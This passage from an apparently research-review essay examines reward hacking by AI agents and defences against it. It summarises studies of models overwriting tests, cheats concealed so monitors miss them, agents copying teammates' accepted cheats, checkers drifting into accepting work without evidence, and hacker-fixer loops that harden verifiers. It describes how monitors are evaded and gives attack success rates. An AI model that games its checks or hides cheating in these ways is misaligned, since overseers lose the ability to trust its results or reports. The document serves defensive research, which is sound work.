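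Hochberg's model shows when the incentive survives. Solving a task honestly earns 1, minus the cost of the effort. Giving up on an impossible task earns 0. Cheating earns 1 unless the monitor catches it, and cheating and concealment each have a small cost. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of crude fakes but only 60% of careful ones, and each cost is 0.05:

| Action on an impossible task | Average payoff |
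|---|---|
| Give up | 0 |
| Submit a crude fake | 1 − 0.95 − 0.05 = 0 |
| Submit a careful fake | 1 − 0.60 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.30 |

Training then favours careful fakes, and the monitor would have to catch more than 90% of them to make giving up the better option. Meanwhile, the number of flags may fall, which looks like progress. The agent may also cheat on solvable tasks if it is unsure which ones are solvable. In one of Hochberg's examples, concealed cheating has a higher expected reward than honest work once the agent thinks there is more than an 8% chance that the task is impossible.

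Hochberg suggests that, instead of relying on a penalty alone, the developer could repair the flaw so that cheating earns no reward, or reward the agent for honestly reporting that a task has no solution. With these numbers, the reward for such a report would have to exceed 0.30, and someone would have to check some of the reports so that the agent doesn't call every hard task impossible. For the duct, the check could be as simple as calculating the minimum pressure loss.

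*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) argues that even rare random audits can deter cheating, but only if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't learn in advance which work the auditor will check, and the penalty is large enough. It also predicts that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. A simulation agent's raw output should therefore go straight into storage that the agent can't change.

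### Why a blind spot is worse than a random error

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested what happens to real monitors during training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems where it could get full marks by overwriting the test function. A monitor penalised answers that looked like cheating. One monitor was a larger language model that read the answer, and another was a probe, a small classifier that reads Qwen3-4B's internal activity.

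Most runs ended in reward hacking with either monitor, although both had been accurate before training. The researchers then simulated monitors whose verdicts were correct except for random errors. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as the real ones or better, even when the real ones had started out more accurate. The model could learn what a real monitor missed, but not when a random error would occur. For example, when the language model was the monitor, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. These explanations made the monitor slightly more likely to miss the cheating.

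Friendly explanations don't affect a mass balance, but its errors are systematic, because it misses every wrong result that conserves mass. An agent can learn to produce such results. A physics check that catches 95% of planted faults could therefore do worse in training than a check that makes random mistakes 10% of the time. Detection rates for planted faults are a poor guide to how a check will perform in training.

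Wong and colleagues also found that monitors suppressed more cheating when they stepped in more often or imposed larger penalties, but models evaded these monitors more often. Adding easier problems to the training reduced cheating. This fits the calculation for the impossible duct, because honest work is a better alternative to cheating when it can succeed.

### How cheating spreads between agents

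Feedback becomes riskier when several agents can read it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written to get past that test. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or report the fault.

Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when working alone, but nearly all cheated after a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats in one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record (34%) also cheated.

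Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any verdict on it. One planted agent cheated in every round. When nobody posted a warning, the share of cheating agents on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

The experiments support two plausible explanations for why agents copy cheats. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission. Among single agents with no cheat to copy, a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted raised cheating from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. A cheat also gives agents a working method, which would explain why they copied cheats the reviewer had rejected.

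These results come from programming tasks, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### What to put in a check report

The shared records in Vaid's experiments contained the cheating code itself. A report that a duct has a mass residual of 3% reveals much less, because it identifies the quantity measured but not a way to fake it. The main danger would be a team log that stores each rejected simulation with the reason it was rejected. It seems safer to send each agent only its own report and keep rejected work out of the team's shared memory.

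Warnings can also reduce cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 teammates to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, the number fell to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Warnings worked less well once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

Publishing every enforcement decision may increase the losses from misconduct. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) simulated a cooperative system in which agents could see all monitoring actions, including punishments. When some agents were adversaries, this visibility increased the group's losses because the other agents could see both the misconduct and the failures of oversight. The study did not separate the effects of these two kinds of information.

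Accurate feedback can also corrupt agents that act as checkers. *PROVE* (Liu, 2026) studies agents that verify each other's work under a rule that they must see evidence before accepting it. When a checker rejected a correct answer for lack of evidence, it received feedback that its verdict was wrong. Over repeated rounds, the checkers came to accept work without evidence. Training that rewarded verdicts for the evidence behind them cut this behaviour from 65.0% to 1.0%. A mass balance written in code does not adapt to feedback on past verdicts, so it cannot drift in this way.

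### Isolation and automatic hardening

The first defence is to run the check in a separate process that recalculates every invariant from the raw pressures and velocities. The agent then can't edit the reported residual or replace the checking code. No published test seems to measure how well this protects physics checks under attack, but good measurements exist for programming tasks.

In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first moved each verifier into its own isolated environment and copied in only the agent's output. They then ran a repair loop with two AI agents. The hacker could read the verifier's code and tried to pass without doing the task. The fixer changed the verifier to block whatever worked. Before accepting a repair, the system reviewed it, replayed known honest solutions and had another agent solve the task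 from scratch. The hacker then attacked the repaired version.

They tested the results on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, using stronger models than the one that made the repairs. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, which had instructions to cheat in the three attack columns:

| Verifier | Attacks without hints that succeed | Attacks using known exploits that succeed | Attacks with access to the verifier's code that succeed | Honest attempts that pass |
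|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Isolated and repaired | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Isolation alone stopped most attacks that relied on known exploits, but it made almost no difference when the attacker could read the verifier's code. Similarly, running a physics check in an isolated process would stop an agent from editing a residual, but the check would still accept a forged flow that conserves mass. Compared with isolation alone, repairs added real protection but lowered honest success by about three percentage points.

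Isolation also depends on what the verifier accepts from the agent. In one task, the system at first copied the agent's whole working folder, so the agent's tests could replace the genuine ones. It later accepted only the file the agent was supposed to change. A physics verifier should similarly accept the agent's arrays of numbers but not its scripts for analysing them.

Hardening seems to work best when many tasks share a verifier. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of the repair loop in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. It reduced the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming tasks, but only from 50% to 39% on Terminal Bench. All the hardened KernelBench tasks use the same verifier, so a repair made for one task protects the others. Conservation checks are similar, because one well-tested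 mass balance can serve many designs.

Repairs can also create false alarms. For KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues tested repairs only against a reference solution, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of compiling custom code that the reference didn't use. A physics version of the loop would be harder, because someone has to decide whether each result that passes is a cheat or a correct design, and nobody knows the right answer for a new design.

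### Held-out conditions and a second solver

Hidden conditions stopped most exploit attempts in OWE-Bench, but those agents were not trained against the hidden conditions. The closest experiment with training is in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Models saw descriptions of trains and had to find the rule for which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". The ordinary verifier checked only whether the rule gave the right direction for the trains shown. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule, and the verifier accepted the list.

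The researchers then renamed the trains and tested the same answer again. A real rule still works after renaming, but an answer that only lists trains by name fails. This metamorphic relation exposed more shortcuts when a model was set to reason for longer. GPT-5-mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of a model that differed only in the verifier. The gap between the scores before and after renaming kept growing with the ordinary verifier, but stayed near zero when the renaming check was the reward. This is the best evidence so far that an invariance check can hold up under training. The evidence is limited because the gap measures only shortcuts that depend on names, and training against the renaming check would hide any shortcut that survives renaming.

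A second solver, written by different people, could expose a design that exploits an error in the first. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works against an agent that is trying to pass. In the impossible duct example, if the second solver caught 95% of the wrong results that passed the first, the chance of a wrong acceptance would fall from 0.5% to 0.025% per attempt, and from 63% to 5% over 200 attempts.

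That figure holds only if the agent cannot practise on the second solver and the two solvers fail in different cases. If both use the same wrong inlet speed or wrongly treat the walls as frictionless, they will agree on a wrong answer.

### Secrecy and useful feedback

Attacks succeed less often when the checks are hidden. After Zeng and colleagues made their repairs, Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of its attacks when it could not see the verifier and 63.1% when it could. Zhong and colleagues describe an exploit on a GPU task that attackers found twice with the code but never in 49 attempts without it.

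Keeping checks secret has drawbacks, though. The agents in the Hugging Face attack expected a check on their methods that OpenAI's grader did not perform. Gans and Holden cite an investigation that found the agents searched for passwords largely to learn how the scorer worked. An agent may also work out a hidden check by submitting many versions and seeing what changes the verdict. Checks based on basic physics are hard to keep secret anyway, because any capable agent can guess that a verifier will test conservation of mass.

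Hiding the checks also deprives honest agents of information they need. The agents that Frochte and Schmidt tested did much better once the task stated how closely a model had to fit its data. It therefore makes sense to publish the requirements and hide the particular cases that test them. The brief for the duct can require mass to balance to within 0.5% and the design to work in gusty air, without specifying which gusts the verifier will simulate.

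Some checks work almost as well when the agent knows about them. An agent that expects the verifier to rename the trains still can't pass with a list of names, and knowing that the verifier will pick a random load doesn't help an agent whose beam program always returns 10 mm. An agent that knows the mass balance formula, however, can aim to satisfy it directly, so that check is better for repair feedback than for the final decision.

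Limiting the number of final submissions keeps the agent from repeatedly probing the hidden cases. With eight attempts at the impossible duct instead of 200, the chance of a wrong acceptance is 4%. The agent could still run the published checks without limit.

During training, a developer can keep one check out of the reward and use it only to watch for concealment. Hochberg proposes comparing how often this check and the one used in the reward flag results. Suppose a mass balance used in the reward and a separate momentum check each flag 10% of results at first. If the mass balance later flags 1% and the momentum check still flags 8%, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the mass balance without fixing the physics. The comparison works only while the momentum check plays no part in training or in choosing which version of the model to keep.

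### What remains exposed

An agent can still pass with a correct solution to the wrong problem if nobody compares its setup with an independent specification. An error that both solvers share, or one that appears only in conditions nobody tests, will also go undetected.

The repaired verifiers are also vulnerable to attackers that know how they work. Opus 5 beat most of them when it could read their code, and newer models are stronger than Opus 5. Zeng and colleagues stopped their repair loop after a fixed budget or when a weaker model found no more exploits, so a stronger model may find others.

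Nobody seems to have trained a simulation agent against conservation checks and then counted how many of its accepted results were wrong. Researchers could do this using flows with known solutions, hiding those solutions from the agent and comparing how often the checks miss wrong results before and after training. Until someone does, we won't know how often a physics check misses errors from an agent optimised against it, even if the check catches nearly all planted faults.
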